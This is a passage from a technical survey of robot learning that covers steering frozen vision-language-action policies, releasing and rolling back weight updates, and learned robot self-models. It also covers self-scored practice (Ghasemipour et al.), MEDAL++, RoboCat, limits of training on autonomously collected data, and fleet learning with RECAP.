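Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, steer the VLA's movements more directly. They first train Physical Intelligence's VLA on a few demonstrations of a task and then freeze it. Two small networks receive a compact summary of the VLA's internal state, called the "RL token". One edits the movement the VLA proposes, and the other learns to predict whether an edit will lead to success. A penalty keeps the edited movement close to the proposal, so practice refines an already reasonable action. After at most a few hours of practice, success at a difficult screw insertion rose from 20% to 65%, and the robot completed the hardest parts of some tasks up to three times faster. A person judged every attempt, and people could take over by remote control.

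Steering can correct a frozen policy only so far. *Beyond Action Residuals* (2026), which adjusts a policy's internal signals, found that overly strong corrections push those signals outside the range the policy learned and degrade its movements. Within that range, steering seems fairly general. *LoRN* (2026) steers several different frozen policies through their noise, and moves controllers trained in simulation onto a physical two-armed robot with two different base models.

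RL Token's small controller keeps its trained weights after a reset, so the robot remains better at inserting screws. Han and colleagues note that a frozen foundation model can coexist with a changing learner. When a robot's model is described as frozen, several billion weights may therefore be fixed while the few that decide what the robot does still change. By the definition at the start, RL Token counts as improvement, whereas RMA and RoboTTT count as adaptation. Zhou and colleagues would still not place RL Token in their higher levels, which exclude systems that depend on human labels.

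### How new weights reach a working robot

LocoFormer, MEM and RoboTTT all come wholly or partly from companies, and all three keep the main weights fixed while the robot works. But these are research systems, and a company may update the robots it sells in some other way. Watching a robot adapt or improve won't show whether its weights have changed. A humanoid that copes with an unexpectedly heavy box may be running an estimator like RMA's, with no lasting change, while one that folds laundry better on Monday than on Friday may have received new weights over the weekend.

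Published methods make lasting changes in at least two ways. In RL Token, the small controller learns while the robot practises under a person's supervision. RECAP, which Xu and colleagues also describe, updates the whole VLA offline, between rounds of data collection on robots. Its data include demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and human interventions. When RECAP specialises a policy for a task, according to Han and colleagues, each round starts again from pretrained weights, so the data accumulate while the policy is rebuilt. A fleet that pools its recordings can be updated offline in the same way. Each update would reach the robot as a new version that stays fixed until the next.

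Zhou and colleagues distinguish between accepting an update and releasing it. Accepting an update means keeping it as the starting point for further learning. Releasing it means allowing a robot to operate with it under stated conditions and safeguards, perhaps only in a restricted trial. Before an update is released, they recommend assessing the policy together with the software that processes its camera images, the interface to the motors, the failure monitor and the backup controller. For example, a monitor that reads a policy's internal signals may stop working properly when the policy changes, even if the new policy is better.

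A bad release also has to be reversible. RegenHarness, a system that Han and colleagues discuss, keeps changes to a robot's harness between missions, but checks them against the robot's earlier abilities and stores versions so it can revert. Restoring one old file may not be enough, because the model, memory, tools and controller have to be compatible with one another. Rollback also can't repair physical wear, such as a worn gear.

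### Drift and forgetting

A frozen policy is attractive because engineers can run it through a thousand trials, copy the file to every robot and know that each one has the policy they tested. But the hardware and its operating conditions change after the trials. Han and colleagues point out that wear or a shift in calibration can make a stored grasp setting wrong without anyone editing the software.

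Adapting within an episode lets a frozen policy handle a wider but still limited range of conditions. Li and colleagues claim this only for the conditions they tested, which were restricted joints and added mass. Adaptation also makes testing harder. A policy with a memory may act differently in the same scene depending on what happened over the last few minutes, so a short trial can miss a problem that appears in a long one. Versions of RoboTTT trained on short sequences did worse on the assembly tasks. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the fast weights, which kept updating for far longer than any training sequence while the slow weights stayed frozen.

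Continual updating can follow the drift, but the test results then describe an earlier version of the robot, and the robot may lose skills it used to have. The same weights serve many tasks, so training on a new task can change weights that an old one relied on. Han and colleagues describe two established remedies. Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, and gradient episodic memory keeps old examples and restricts updates that conflict with them. Protecting old skills too strongly can hinder new learning. A network can also become harder to train after repeated training, so a robot that seems stable may have stopped learning.

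How serious forgetting is for current VLAs remains unsettled. Han and colleagues cite one study in which pretrained VLAs resisted forgetting well and recovered degraded skills while replaying earlier data. Memory Anchors chooses replay examples from where tasks conflict, which suggests that those conflicts persist. Replay looks workable for a developer that keeps the old data and has the resources to train on it again, but less obviously so for a single robot learning by itself in a kitchen.

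Zhou and colleagues report that, in simulated tests by Coursey and colleagues, methods that reduced forgetting of learned skills did not reliably preserve safe behaviour when conditions changed. Stronger penalties for unsafe actions could also lower success at the task.

Steering a frozen base partly solves this problem. In *Dream to Remember*, returning the noise to its original random distribution turns the steering off and restores the original policy. The old skills are therefore still in the weights, but the robot can lose the ability to use them. Han and colleagues write that this happens when a new selector stops choosing a movement, a memory entry overrides it, or a revised interface no longer calls it correctly. Checking that the base model's file is unchanged would not detect any of these failures, so someone has to retest the robot on the old task.

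## Robots that learn a model of their own body

Wear, a bent link or a broken leg can make a robot's old movements wrong. RMA compensates by adjusting one of the policy's inputs while the robot walks. A robot can also use a self-model, a learned model of its own body and how it moves, to work out what its body is now like and plan new movements for it. Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the origins of self-modeling* that a robot can try out possible movements inside the model instead of through costly physical experiments. Engineers normally write such models by hand, from design drawings and equations. The longest-running effort to have robots learn them comes from Hod Lipson and his students, first at Cornell University and later at Columbia.

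### Sixteen movements and a shortened leg

In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Lipson tested a four-legged robot with eight motorised joints. It could sense the angle of each joint and the tilt of its main body. They gave its software the number of parts but not their arrangement, so the possible bodies included long chains and branching trees.

The robot began with an arbitrary movement and recorded how its body tilted. The software then built 15 candidate bodies, each a small physics simulation, and kept adjusting them so that the same movement would produce roughly the same tilt. One movement reveals little, so quite different bodies could fit the record. To tell them apart, the software searched for the movement on which the candidates disagreed most. If $\hat s_k(a)$ is what candidate $k$ predicts the sensors will register during movement $a$, and $D$ measures how far the predictions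 differ, the next movement is

$$a^*=\arg\max_a D\big(\hat s_1(a),\ldots,\hat s_{15}(a)\big)$$

The robot performed this movement, and the next round of fitting altered or dropped the candidates that had predicted the result badly. After 16 rounds, the software took the most accurate candidate, searched in simulation for a gait that moved it forward, and sent that gait to the real robot. Learning to walk by physical trial and error took hundreds or thousands of tests at the time, but this robot needed only 16 because the software also ran about 250,000 simulations.

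The researchers ran the process 30 times and compared it with two versions that used random movements. The robot found the correct arrangement of its parts in 13 runs when it chose movements by disagreement between candidate models, and in seven and eight runs with the random versions. Even the better method failed in 17 runs, and a robot that doesn't know its own shape can't check which ones. But the researchers found that candidates that still disagreed at the end tended to be less accurate, so they continued with the run whose candidates agreed most. When the real robot tried 30 gaits planned with that model, it clearly tended to move forward, though not always as far as predicted.

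They then removed the lower part of one leg. The cycle started again from the best model, but now the software kept the arrangement of parts fixed and adjusted only their sizes. After 16 more movements, its estimate of the damaged leg's true length of 9.7 cm was wrong by 2.17 cm on average, compared with 4.55 and 5.60 cm for the random versions. The estimate was close enough to plan a different gait, and the robot went on moving forward. Fixing the arrangement made the search much easier, but it meant the software could not have discovered a leg reattached in the wrong place. Olaf Sporns, a neuroscientist at Indiana University, told Weiss of Science News that the work offered a new way toward robots that can compensate for damage.

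### From the gripper to the whole body

In its later robots, the group replaced the hand-built simulations with neural networks. In 2019 Kwiatkowski and Lipson had a four-jointed arm make about 1,000 random movements, which roboticists call babbling, and trained a network on the recordings to predict the gripper's position. Evarts (2019), in *A Step Closer to Self-Aware Machines*, the university's own account, reports that after less than 35 hours of training the model matched the real arm to within about four centimetres. The arm picked up objects and dropped them into a container every time when it could correct its position between steps, and 44% of the time when it worked from the model alone. According to Discover's *Scientists Gave This Robot Arm a 'Self Image' and Watched it Learn*, the arm could also write "hi" with a marker without further training, since a model of the body is not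 tied to one task.

A model that predicts only the gripper's position can't tell whether the elbow will hit a shelf. Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, therefore trained a network that can be queried about any point in space. It takes in the point's coordinates, $X$, and a set of joint angles, $A$, and outputs the distance $d$ from the point to the surface of the robot:

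$$d=F\big(C(X),K(A)\big)$$

Here $C$ is a small network that processes the point, $K$ is another that processes the joint angles, and $F$ combines the two results. The distance is zero on the robot's surface. Because the angles can describe a pose the robot has not yet taken, a planner can compute in advance where the elbow would be.

For training, five depth cameras recorded the arm in 7,888 random poses, taking about eight seconds per pose. The model was accurate to about 1% of the workspace. To make the arm touch a ball, the software takes points on the ball's surface and adjusts the joint angles until the predicted distances are close to zero, without changing the network's weights. In 100 simulated tasks with an obstacle in the way, the planner produced 95 paths that the model predicted would avoid collisions, and 92 of them did.

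In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023, published in a journal in 2025), Hu, Lin and Lipson used one ordinary camera, rather than five calibrated depth cameras, to learn an arm's shape. Their network also takes in a point and four joint angles, but it predicts two quantities: $\sigma$, whether the body fills the point, and $\alpha$, whether the camera can see it there. Adding up the product of $\sigma$ and $\alpha$ at $M$ points along a line of sight gives the brightness $p$ of one pixel in a predicted silhouette.

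$$p=\sum_{k=1}^{M}\sigma_k\,\alpha_k$$

Training reduces the difference between this silhouette and the real one, so it requires no 3D measurements. A single camera is enough because turning the arm's first two joints shows the camera new sides of the arm. The dataset had 10,000 small images, a fifth of them set aside for validation. The network learned the body accurately enough to steer the tip of the arm along a spiral and around obstacles.

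Hu, Lin and Lipson compare this to a person learning from a mirror, but the comparison leaves out the help they gave the robot. They painted the arm black and blue, placed it against a plain background and used colour to separate it from the rest of the picture. They also supplied the camera's position.

Self-modelling should matter more for complicated bodies. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that its advantage over learning a task directly rose with the number of joints ($R^2=0.90$). *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (2022) describes a robot with 12 joints that learned how it moves from a single camera on its body. Soft robots are even harder to describe by hand. In MIT CSAIL's *Robots that know themselves*, a system called NJF learns from random motions how each motor command moves the body, and can then use one camera to control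 the robot at about 12 Hz. *BendGS* (2026) applies self-modelling to continuum robots, which bend along their length instead of at joints. Lipson's group published its own model of such a robot the same year.

### Finding the damage

A self-model can reveal damage because its predictions stop matching the damaged body. Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared the model's current error with its usual error and treated a large gap as a sign that something had changed. To identify the change, their software searched for the joint angles that best explained the shape the cameras saw, then compared these with the angles the robot had been commanded to reach.

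When the researchers unplugged one motor, the search inferred an angle of about 90 degrees for that joint whatever the command, which identified the motor as broken. When they attached a plastic stick to the end of the arm, the inferred and commanded angles agreed but the predicted shape was still wrong, so the body itself must have changed. The method covers only these two explanations, and the researchers left cases where a motor breaks and the body changes at the same time for later work. After fifty new observations and about eight minutes of further training, the model's predictions again fit the altered body.

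Hu, Lin and Lipson fitted a bent link to mimic an overloaded arm, so the camera image no longer matched the predicted one. They retrained the model on 10 to 10,000 new images, and its error fell. In both experiments, the measure of recovery was whether the model matched the body again. The 2019 arm is better evidence that control also recovers. Kwiatkowski and Lipson replaced one part with a longer, deformed one and retrained the model, and the arm then picked up objects almost as well as before.

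Eight minutes is slow compared with LocoFormer, which had a robot walking on three legs within seconds. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) explains the trade-off. Methods that adapt the controller directly can work very well for a well-defined task, but they often assume the damaged robot still moves much like the one in the original simulation. Learning a self-model takes more data but can handle much larger changes. A robot could reasonably combine the two approaches, using quick adaptation to stay upright while it collects data for a new model.

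### Good pictures, wrong joints

A self-model has to be checked for accuracy before a planner relies on it, and matching a camera image is weak evidence that it is accurate. Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, compared two models of the same simulated arm. The models differed only in the positions and directions of the joint axes, which came from images in one model and from measured positions of the end of the arm in the other. The two models produced almost equally good pictures, and changing the background from white to black reversed which one scored better. Yet the image-based model misplaced the end of the arm by 34.19 mm on average, compared with 2.49 mm for the other.

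The planner's calculations didn't expose the problem either. In both models, it found joint angles that appeared to bring the arm within about 0.03 mm of its targets, but when the simulated arm carried out the commands, it missed by 7.6 mm with the image-based axes and 2.3 mm with the measured ones. This matters for the single-camera work because Hu, Lin and Lipson measured accuracy by comparing silhouettes, which they acknowledge is a limitation.

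Chen and Tan address this by measuring where the robot actually goes. When predicting where the end of a real six-jointed arm would be, their self-model had a median error of 6.4 mm, compared with 11.7 mm for a calibrated standard model. But on the 12 targets that the arm reached with both models, the median miss without feedback was larger with the self-model, at 6.0 mm compared with 4.8 mm. Their method also needs people to specify which parts connect to which.

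### What an updated self-model changes

A self-model predicts the geometry and motion of a robot's body, and some versions also predict how the body responds to motor commands. Retraining the model can restore a damaged robot's control of its body, or extend that control to a stick that lengthens the arm's reach. In these experiments the planner did not have to change, because the same search found different movements when it used the updated model.

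In *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026) divide a humanoid's state into its policy, perception, memory, planning workflow and body. They separate this state from the parameters that govern how experience updates it. A self-model belongs to the body component, so it is part of the learner, $x$, and not of the improvement procedure, $\varphi$. None of the Lipson group's damage experiments changed $\varphi$.

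The 2006 robot looks most like an exception because it chose its own experiments. It used what it learned in one round to choose its movement in the next, which made its learning more efficient. But the researchers supplied the rule for choosing, which was to pick the movement for which the candidate models' predictions differed most, and that rule stayed the same for all 16 rounds.

Learning one thing can also make the next easier for a robot to learn. Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues reused $K$, the part of their network that processes joint angles, to predict the position of the gripper. They kept what $K$ had learned and trained only two added layers. The error was about 0.5 cm, compared with 1.3 cm for an identical network trained from scratch. The researchers decided to reuse $K$, so the robot had not changed its own learning procedure.

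In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues count an update as self-evolution only if it comes from experience, lasts, and involves some initiative by the robot. Retraining a self-model meets the first two conditions, but the third is less clear for the arms, since the researchers decided when to collect new data and retrain. Nguyen and colleagues also find that current safeguards for self-updating robots mostly don't cover changes to the body model. This matters in practice because a planner that uses the model to avoid collisions can accept a dangerous path if the model puts the elbow in the wrong place.

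### Whether a self-model amounts to self-awareness

Lipson has linked this work to self-awareness for years. In 2019, according to Evarts, he said the arm's ability to imagine itself was crude compared with a human's but "on the path to machine self-awareness". He and Kwiatkowski conjectured that self-awareness in humans may have evolved because imagining one's own body is useful. They also warned that self-awareness implies "some loss of control". In a 2022 statement from Columbia Engineering, Lipson called self-modelling "a primitive form of self-awareness", though "trivial compared to that of humans". Hu, Lin and Lipson also discuss the few species that recognise themselves in mirrors, but acknowledge that robots are far from the cognition of living beings.

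If self-awareness just means having an accurate model of one's body and planning with it, these robots have some, but so does an ordinary factory arm whose engineers wrote the model by hand. Few people would call that arm self-aware. A robot that learns its model can replace it when its body changes, which is useful. But the experiments measure distances and success rates. They don't test the conjecture about evolution or show that the robots experience anything.

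A narrower question is whether a robot can tell which body is its own. This question did not arise for the Lipson group's arms, because each was the only moving thing in view. *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested it with a Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, placed in front of a camera with a person. Separate software outlined both bodies, but nobody labelled which was the robot. The system learned from timing, because the robot's joint readings match its own outline at that moment and rarely match any outline from another moment. The trained system picked the right body more than 99.5% of the time, and did equally well in simulation when the second body was an identical robot.

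The researchers then used the selected outlines to train a self-model. Telling the bodies apart was essential, because when they deliberately swapped some of the outlines, the predicted body began to include faint traces of the other one. With the correct outlines, the real robot brought its hand within 10 cm of a small lamp in 44 of 50 trials. That margin is generous, about the width of the hand, but it was enough to switch the lamp on. The model contains no physics, so it could not help the robot balance, and the robot needed external support while copying a person's whole-body poses.

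Chen, Gao and colleagues define the self operationally, as the visible body whose movements agree with the robot's internal readings. In *Building a robotic self*, Butz, Hafner and Lanillos (2026) similarly propose that a robot has a "minimal self" if its mechanisms can handle the questions "is this my body?" and "did I do it?" They set subjective experience aside because current models cannot address human experience directly.

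Examples from Butz and colleagues show why passing a test for self-recognition doesn't establish that a robot experiences anything. In the mirror test, an experimenter secretly marks an animal's face and watches whether the animal uses its reflection to find the mark. A robot can do the same with two trained networks, one that predicts what its face looks like and another that guides its hand there. A sticker makes the first network's prediction wrong, and the error triggers the reach. This explains the behaviour completely, whether or not the robot has any experience. Butz and colleagues also caution that people may attribute agency, or a self, to a machine because of how it looks and moves.

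Evarts reports that by the end of the 2019 work, Kwiatkowski and Lipson were exploring whether robots could model their own minds as well as their bodies. Such a model would be more relevant to recursive improvement if it could predict how a change in training would affect later learning, whereas the self-models described here predict where an arm or leg will be.

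## Robots that practise and score their own attempts

A self-model can predict where a robot's arm will end up, but it can't determine whether the attempt succeeded. To practise alone, a robot needs a way to score each attempt and a way to reset the scene for the next one. People usually do both. In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025) used a copy of the model that controls the robot to score the attempts. They completed the project at Google DeepMind in April 2024 and published it at the NeurIPS conference the following year.

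### Counting the steps that remain

The researchers start with PaLI, a vision-language model with 3 billion weights, and train it on human demonstrations to copy the demonstrators' actions (ordinary behaviour cloning) and to predict how many time steps remain until the goal. Nobody has to label the images with the remaining steps, because these can be counted from the recording. If a demonstration reaches its goal at step 90, the image from step 50 has 40 steps to go.

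In the second stage, one copy of the trained model is frozen and acts as the scorer while another copy practises. Let $d(o,g)$ be the number of steps that the scorer expects the robot to need to reach goal $g$ from what it observes, $o$. The reward for an action is the fall in that number:

$$r_t=d(o_t,g)-d(o_{t+1},g)$$

If the prediction falls from 40 to 36, the action scores 4. If the arm then knocks the block away and the prediction rises to 45, that action scores −9. Once the prediction falls below a very small threshold, the software counts the attempt as a success and ends it. The researchers found this more reliable than training the model to answer a yes-or-no question about success.

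Since an action may only pay off later, training also credits it with the rewards that follow, each discounted by a factor $\gamma=0.9$ per step:

$$R_t=\sum_{i=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,i-t}\,r_i$$

Suppose the predictions during an attempt are 40, 36, 33 and 38. The rewards are then 4, 3 and −5, and the first action's return is $4+0.9\times3+0.81\times(-5)=2.65$. A simple reinforcement-learning method called REINFORCE makes each action more likely in proportion to its return, or less likely if the return is negative. After 16 such updates, the software discards the data and the robot collects a new batch with the updated policy.

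The scorer learned from demonstrations, so it estimates how long the demonstrators would have taken to finish from a given position. Its scores favour situations that the demonstrators handled well, but the robot can still become faster than they were. In a toy example, a dot had to reach a target, and the demonstrations passed through five other points on the way. Imitation copied the detour, but practice with the scorer's reward soon produced a nearly direct path.

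The predictions can be quite sensitive to small visual changes. In one simulation, a socket began to slip as a two-armed robot was fitting a peg into it. The slip was barely visible in one of the four camera views and invisible in the rest, but the predictions immediately spread out to include long recoveries. Much of this ability comes from PaLI's earlier training on images and text. When the researchers built the scorer from vision and language models that had been trained separately, practice worked less well, even with four times as many demonstrations.

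### Twenty hours with blocks, eight with a banana

The main real-world test used LanguageTable, a set of stations where a robot arm pushes coloured blocks around a table to follow written instructions. Robots at three or four stations practised at the same time and trained one shared policy. After about 20 hours of practice over five days, success at pushing one block to another rose from about 62% to about 87%. The practice added only about 3% to the number of recorded episodes of this task. Quadrupling the demonstrations without practice left success at about 62%. In simulation, adding 10% more robot time as practice raised success from 45% to 75%, while eight times as many demonstrations raised it only to 60%.

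One operator looked after all the stations. The operator put back blocks that fell off, shuffled any table that had gone three to five minutes without a shuffle, and could stop an attempt if a station got into a bad state, but did not score anything. Pushing blocks suits this kind of supervision because the robot can start another instruction from almost any arrangement of blocks. But the stations still had to be set up correctly, and the researchers left a later trial out of their main results because some operators had not done this. In that trial, another model generated the practice instructions, and success seemed to improve on every type of task.

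Ghasemipour and colleagues also claim that practice can teach skills well beyond the demonstrations. To test this, they replaced the blocks with an artificial banana. The policy had already practised with blocks, but the demonstrations didn't include a banana or a table without blocks. Two robot stations practised for about eight hours, and the success rate rose from about 63% to 85%. A banana tends to spin when pushed off-centre, and the robot learned to push at the middle or the tips. Nobody had demonstrated this, so it counts as a new behaviour. But the policy succeeded in most attempts before it practised with the banana, so this is closer to adapting a known skill to an awkward object than to learning a new one from scratch.

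The peg task gives weaker evidence of self-scoring. Its cameras could not show whether the peg was fully inserted, so the researchers added a small bonus when the simulator registered success. They built a real-world version of the task but ran out of time to finish the practice experiment.

Too much practice can also lower the success rate again. The paper attributes this to over-optimising the reward but doesn't establish the exact cause. One plausible explanation is that the policy drifts into situations that the demonstrations don't cover, where a frozen scorer is most likely to be wrong. The robot may then keep giving itself higher scores while getting worse at the task, so someone has to measure real success and decide when to stop. Practice changes the policy, which is part of the learner, $x$, but not the scorer, the update rule or the stopping decision, which are part of the procedure,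 $\varphi$.

### Learning to undo the task

A robot practising peg insertion has a harder reset problem, because it must remove the peg before it can try again. One solution is to train one policy for the task and another for the reset. *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026), which describes a system that chooses what to practise, traces this approach to an earlier method called Leave No Trace. In *Self-Improving Robots*, Sharma, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) applied this approach to a real arm that learned from camera images. Their method, MEDAL++, switches at fixed intervals between a forward policy that does the task and a backward policy that undoes it.

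MEDAL++ also learns its own reward. A classifier, $C$, estimates the probability that a scene $s$ comes from the end of a human demonstration and not from the robot's own attempts. The forward policy receives

$$r(s)=-\log\big(1-C(s)\big)$$

A scene that the classifier rates at 0.5 receives a reward of about 0.69, and one rated at 0.9 receives about 2.30. The backward policy has its own classifier, which learns to recognise the earlier parts of the demonstrations, so that policy learns to return the scene to any of the states an expert passes through. This gives the forward policy varied starting points.

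Both classifiers keep learning during practice, unlike the frozen scorer in the Google DeepMind work. The scenes the robot has just reached serve as negative examples, so if the robot reaches a scene that wrongly earns a high score, later training lowers that score. This makes the reward harder to exploit. The rule for training the classifiers stays the same.

For each task, people recorded 50 demonstrations of doing it and 50 of undoing it, and the robot then practised for 10 to 30 hours. Success at inserting a soft peg rose from 4% to 52%, at hanging a cloth on a hook from 26% to 62%, and at covering a bowl with a cloth from 12% to 46%. Success at grasping a cube from positions outside the demonstrations rose from 8% to 82%. The robot also learned to try again after a missed grasp or insertion, whereas the policy trained only to imitate the demonstrations often carried on as if the grasp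 had worked.

People reset the scene throughout the first half hour and about once an hour after that, although the robot sometimes ran for several hours unattended. Sharma and colleagues note that it could get stuck even in a state it was physically able to leave. They compared MEDAL++ with a policy that imitated the original 50 forward demonstrations. The comparison shows that practice helped, but not that it was a better use of people's time than recording more demonstrations.

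### RoboCat's specialists

A different robot policy can also provide the reset. *RoboCat* (Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues, 2023) used pairs of tasks in which one ends where the other begins. After a robot has put a gear on a peg, it can switch to a policy for removing gears, which resets the first task and gives the robot practice at the second.

RoboCat is a single policy that handles many tasks on several kinds of arm and is given each task as a picture of the desired result. To add a task, people record 100 to 1,000 demonstrations, and the researchers fine-tune a copy of RoboCat on them. This copy then attempts the task on real robots, which produces many more recordings. The researchers train the next version of RoboCat on these recordings, the demonstrations and all the earlier data. The copy does not improve while it collects data, so any gain appears only in the next version.

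Even failed attempts can be useful in this scheme. A robot that misses the peg has still reached the scene shown in its last image, so training can treat that image as the goal. The system must also identify which attempts achieved the intended task. Crowd workers marked the moment of success in earlier recordings, and the researchers trained success detectors on those labels.

The new data gave the next generalist more skills and, according to Bousmalis and colleagues, better performance on existing tasks. They call the process a basic building block for autonomous improvement and report one successful round. That result doesn't show that repeated rounds would keep helping, and Ghasemipour and colleagues warn that imitating attempts with relabelled goals can fail to improve a policy.

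### When more of the robot's own data stops helping

The main contrary evidence comes from *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?* by Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues (2024). They trained a policy on human demonstrations, let it run, and then trained on both the demonstrations and its successful attempts. Their study covered two real and five simulated tasks, with more than 100 hours of autonomous collection and over 10,000 real-world evaluation runs.

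Training on the robot's own data improved success by about 10 to 20% on average. In most cases the gain levelled off as the data grew, and in a few, success fell slightly. Repeating the process for two to four rounds gave similar results. Some tasks improved for a while, and one simulated insertion task got worse. Adding a few more human demonstrations usually helped more than adding the robot's own successes, sometimes even when there were ten times as many successes.

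A policy succeeds mostly where it is already competent, so its successful attempts contain few examples of the situations it can't handle. They may also add slightly inconsistent movements to the training data, which matter most at delicate moments such as an insertion. When the researchers had the robot practise from starting positions close to its failures, it improved no more than when it practised from random ones. But human demonstrations from those positions helped more than the same number from random positions.

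The researchers got these results after choosing tasks that were easy to automate. They first planned to study laundry, then narrowed the task to folding a sock. Even with 200 demonstrations and 700 hand-labelled attempts, their success detector was wrong in 10 to 20% of cases. They switched to hanging an oven mitt on a hook, where simple colour checks could detect success, but an unchanged policy succeeded less often over several hundred attempts. Its success rate recovered after the mitt had rested for a few hours, so they suspect that handling had bent the mitt out of shape. The mitt also got stuck under the hook or fell out of reach about once in 100 attempts, until they tied a string to it so the robot could pull it back. They eventually used rigid objects for the main experiments. *Physical AI* (2026) concludes from this study that autonomous collection moves some human work from steering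 the robot to maintaining the setup, checking results and controlling risk.

Mirchandani and colleagues mostly trained one policy per task from scratch, and they say that large pretrained models or policies trained on many tasks may behave differently. Ghasemipour and colleagues used an extensively pretrained scorer and policy, and their reward also let the robot learn from failed attempts. On LanguageTable, quadrupling the already huge human dataset made no difference, but Mirchandani and colleagues started with between 2 and 100 demonstrations per task, so each new one could teach the policy a lot. Practice therefore looks most useful once more demonstrations have stopped helping, provided the robot can learn from more than its own easy successes.

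Pretraining alone may not be enough, though. *Mulligan* (October 2026) again found that retraining a policy on its autonomous attempts made the policy worse. In its remedy, a human operator sets up scenes like those in which the robot has failed and steps in when it fails again. Across three real and two simulated tasks, this improved the policy faster than spreading the same number of episodes evenly. A separate model, trained on the robot's failures to rank possible actions, helped further in later rounds without changing the policy itself.

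### Finding successes the policy would miss

Other recent methods try to make the robot's own data more informative by helping it succeed where it would normally fail. In *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (Zhang and Shah, 2026), a vision-language model draws a path for the gripper on the first camera image. The policy then proposes five movements at each decision, and the software picks the one closest to the path. Training on the successful attempts raised the success rate on a simulated block-stacking task from 31.3% to 59.2%.

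On four real tasks, these attempts were about as useful for training as the same number of human demonstrations. For example, after training on 50 recordings of picking up a computer mouse, the policy succeeded in 13 of 20 trials when the robot had made the recordings and 12 of 20 when people had. Zhang and Shah acknowledge that their method can only choose among movements the policy already proposes.

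*CoachSI* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses long tasks on which a policy has the necessary skills but stops partway. Once a policy had stalled, 97% of continuations made no further progress within 320 steps. The "coach" is a frozen vision-language model that looks at the scene and picks the next step from a list prepared for the task, such as turning on a particular burner. The policy receives that step as an instruction and chooses the movements itself. Giving the policy the correct next step raised the share of continuations that completed another part of the task 4.6-fold, though only by 10.5 percentage points.

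The researchers then keep the coached attempts that succeed, replace the step-by-step instructions with the original task instruction, and fine-tune the policy so that it learns to take the next step without the coach. Across 18 simulated kitchen tasks, the policy's unaided success rate rose from 47.4% to 59.3% after training with a coach that read a text description of the scene from the simulator. With a coach that saw only camera images, it reached 56.8%.

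The comparisons fit the explanation for why ordinary self-collected data adds so little. Fine-tuning on the policy's uncoached successes raised its success rate by 4.5 points, while fine-tuning on coached successes raised it by 11.9, even though there were fewer coached attempts. About a third of the coached successes began in situations where the policy failed without the coach. More human demonstrations added only 2.0 points, probably because the policy had already trained on demonstrations from the same benchmark. Using the coach during the final test, without fine-tuning, lowered the success rate to 41.9% because the coach sometimes redirected attempts that would have worked. Keeping only successful attempts removed those mistakes from the training data.

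*Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (2026) also reports that carefully selected robot data can match expert demonstrations. In its system, a language-model agent and a trained policy share each task, and retraining lets the agent hand over to the policy earlier. A second round on 30 tasks cut time and cost per attempt by another 18 to 27%. This made the system faster and cheaper to run, but its success rate had almost no room to improve because it was already above 98%.

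Both CoachSI and this system ran in simulation, so neither had to reset a physical scene between attempts. *ALOE* (2026), which trains VLAs through real-world practice, relies on human supervision during the attempts and names automated resets as the next step. *Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies* (2026) suggests that a policy trained to recover from disturbed scenes might be able to continue from whatever state its own failures leave behind, but leaves that to future work.

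## Fleets that pool experience into one shared policy

A robot that practises alone gathers experience slowly and mostly at a single table. A company with many robots can pool their recordings, train one policy on them and send that policy to every robot. RECAP, Learning While Deploying and Collective Experience Learning, which appeared between November 2025 and October 2026, all work this way. They differ in how many robots take part and, more importantly, in what people still have to supply.

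### RECAP: marking actions as better or worse

In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used RECAP to train a vision-language-action (VLA) model from Physical Intelligence to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. The model learned from demonstrations, the robots' own attempts and expert corrections.

The robots' own attempts are the hardest to use, because a policy that simply copied them would learn its own mistakes. A failure may also result from a mistake made well before it. Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025), the company's account for general readers, gives the example of a robot that struggles to fit a portafilter (the handled basket that holds the coffee) into an espresso machine because it picked the portafilter up at the wrong angle.

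RECAP looks for such mistakes with a value function, a separate model that, like Ghasemipour and colleagues' scorer, estimates how far the robot is from finishing. Each time step costs one point, and a failed attempt brings a large extra penalty. The value $V(o)$ of what the robot observes is the total it can expect from then on, so a value of −400 means that about 400 steps remain. The advantage of an action compares the progress over the next 50 steps with the time they took:

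$$A_t=\sum_{i=t}^{t+49} r_i+V(o_{t+50})-V(o_t)$$

If the value rises from −400 to −330, the robot has made 70 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps, and the advantage is +20. If it rises only to −380, the advantage is −30. A bad grasp can therefore get a low advantage immediately, if the value function has learned that such grasps make the insertion slow or impossible.

RECAP then trains the VLA on all the data, good and bad, with a short text label on most examples that marks the advantage as positive or negative. The VLA learns both kinds of action, and when the robot is working, the software prompts the VLA for the positive kind. An advantage counts as positive if it is above a threshold that the researchers set for each task, usually so that about 40% of the data from the robots' latest attempts qualified. For T-shirts and shorts, they raised the threshold until only about 10% did, because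 the policy already folded these reliably but slowly. Expert corrections always count as positive. This assumes the experts are always right, although Amin and colleagues acknowledge that corrections vary in quality and do little to improve subtler qualities such as speed.

Adding the robots' experience more than doubled successes per hour at making espresso and at the hardest laundry task, and roughly halved the failure rate. For T-shirts and shorts, four robots made 300 attempts in each of two rounds without corrections, and successes per hour rose by 50%. Box assembly needed more data, with 600 attempts without corrections and 360 with them per round. Its successes per hour fell after the first round but ended at about twice the starting level after the second. Restarting each round from the pretrained model helped avoid drift.

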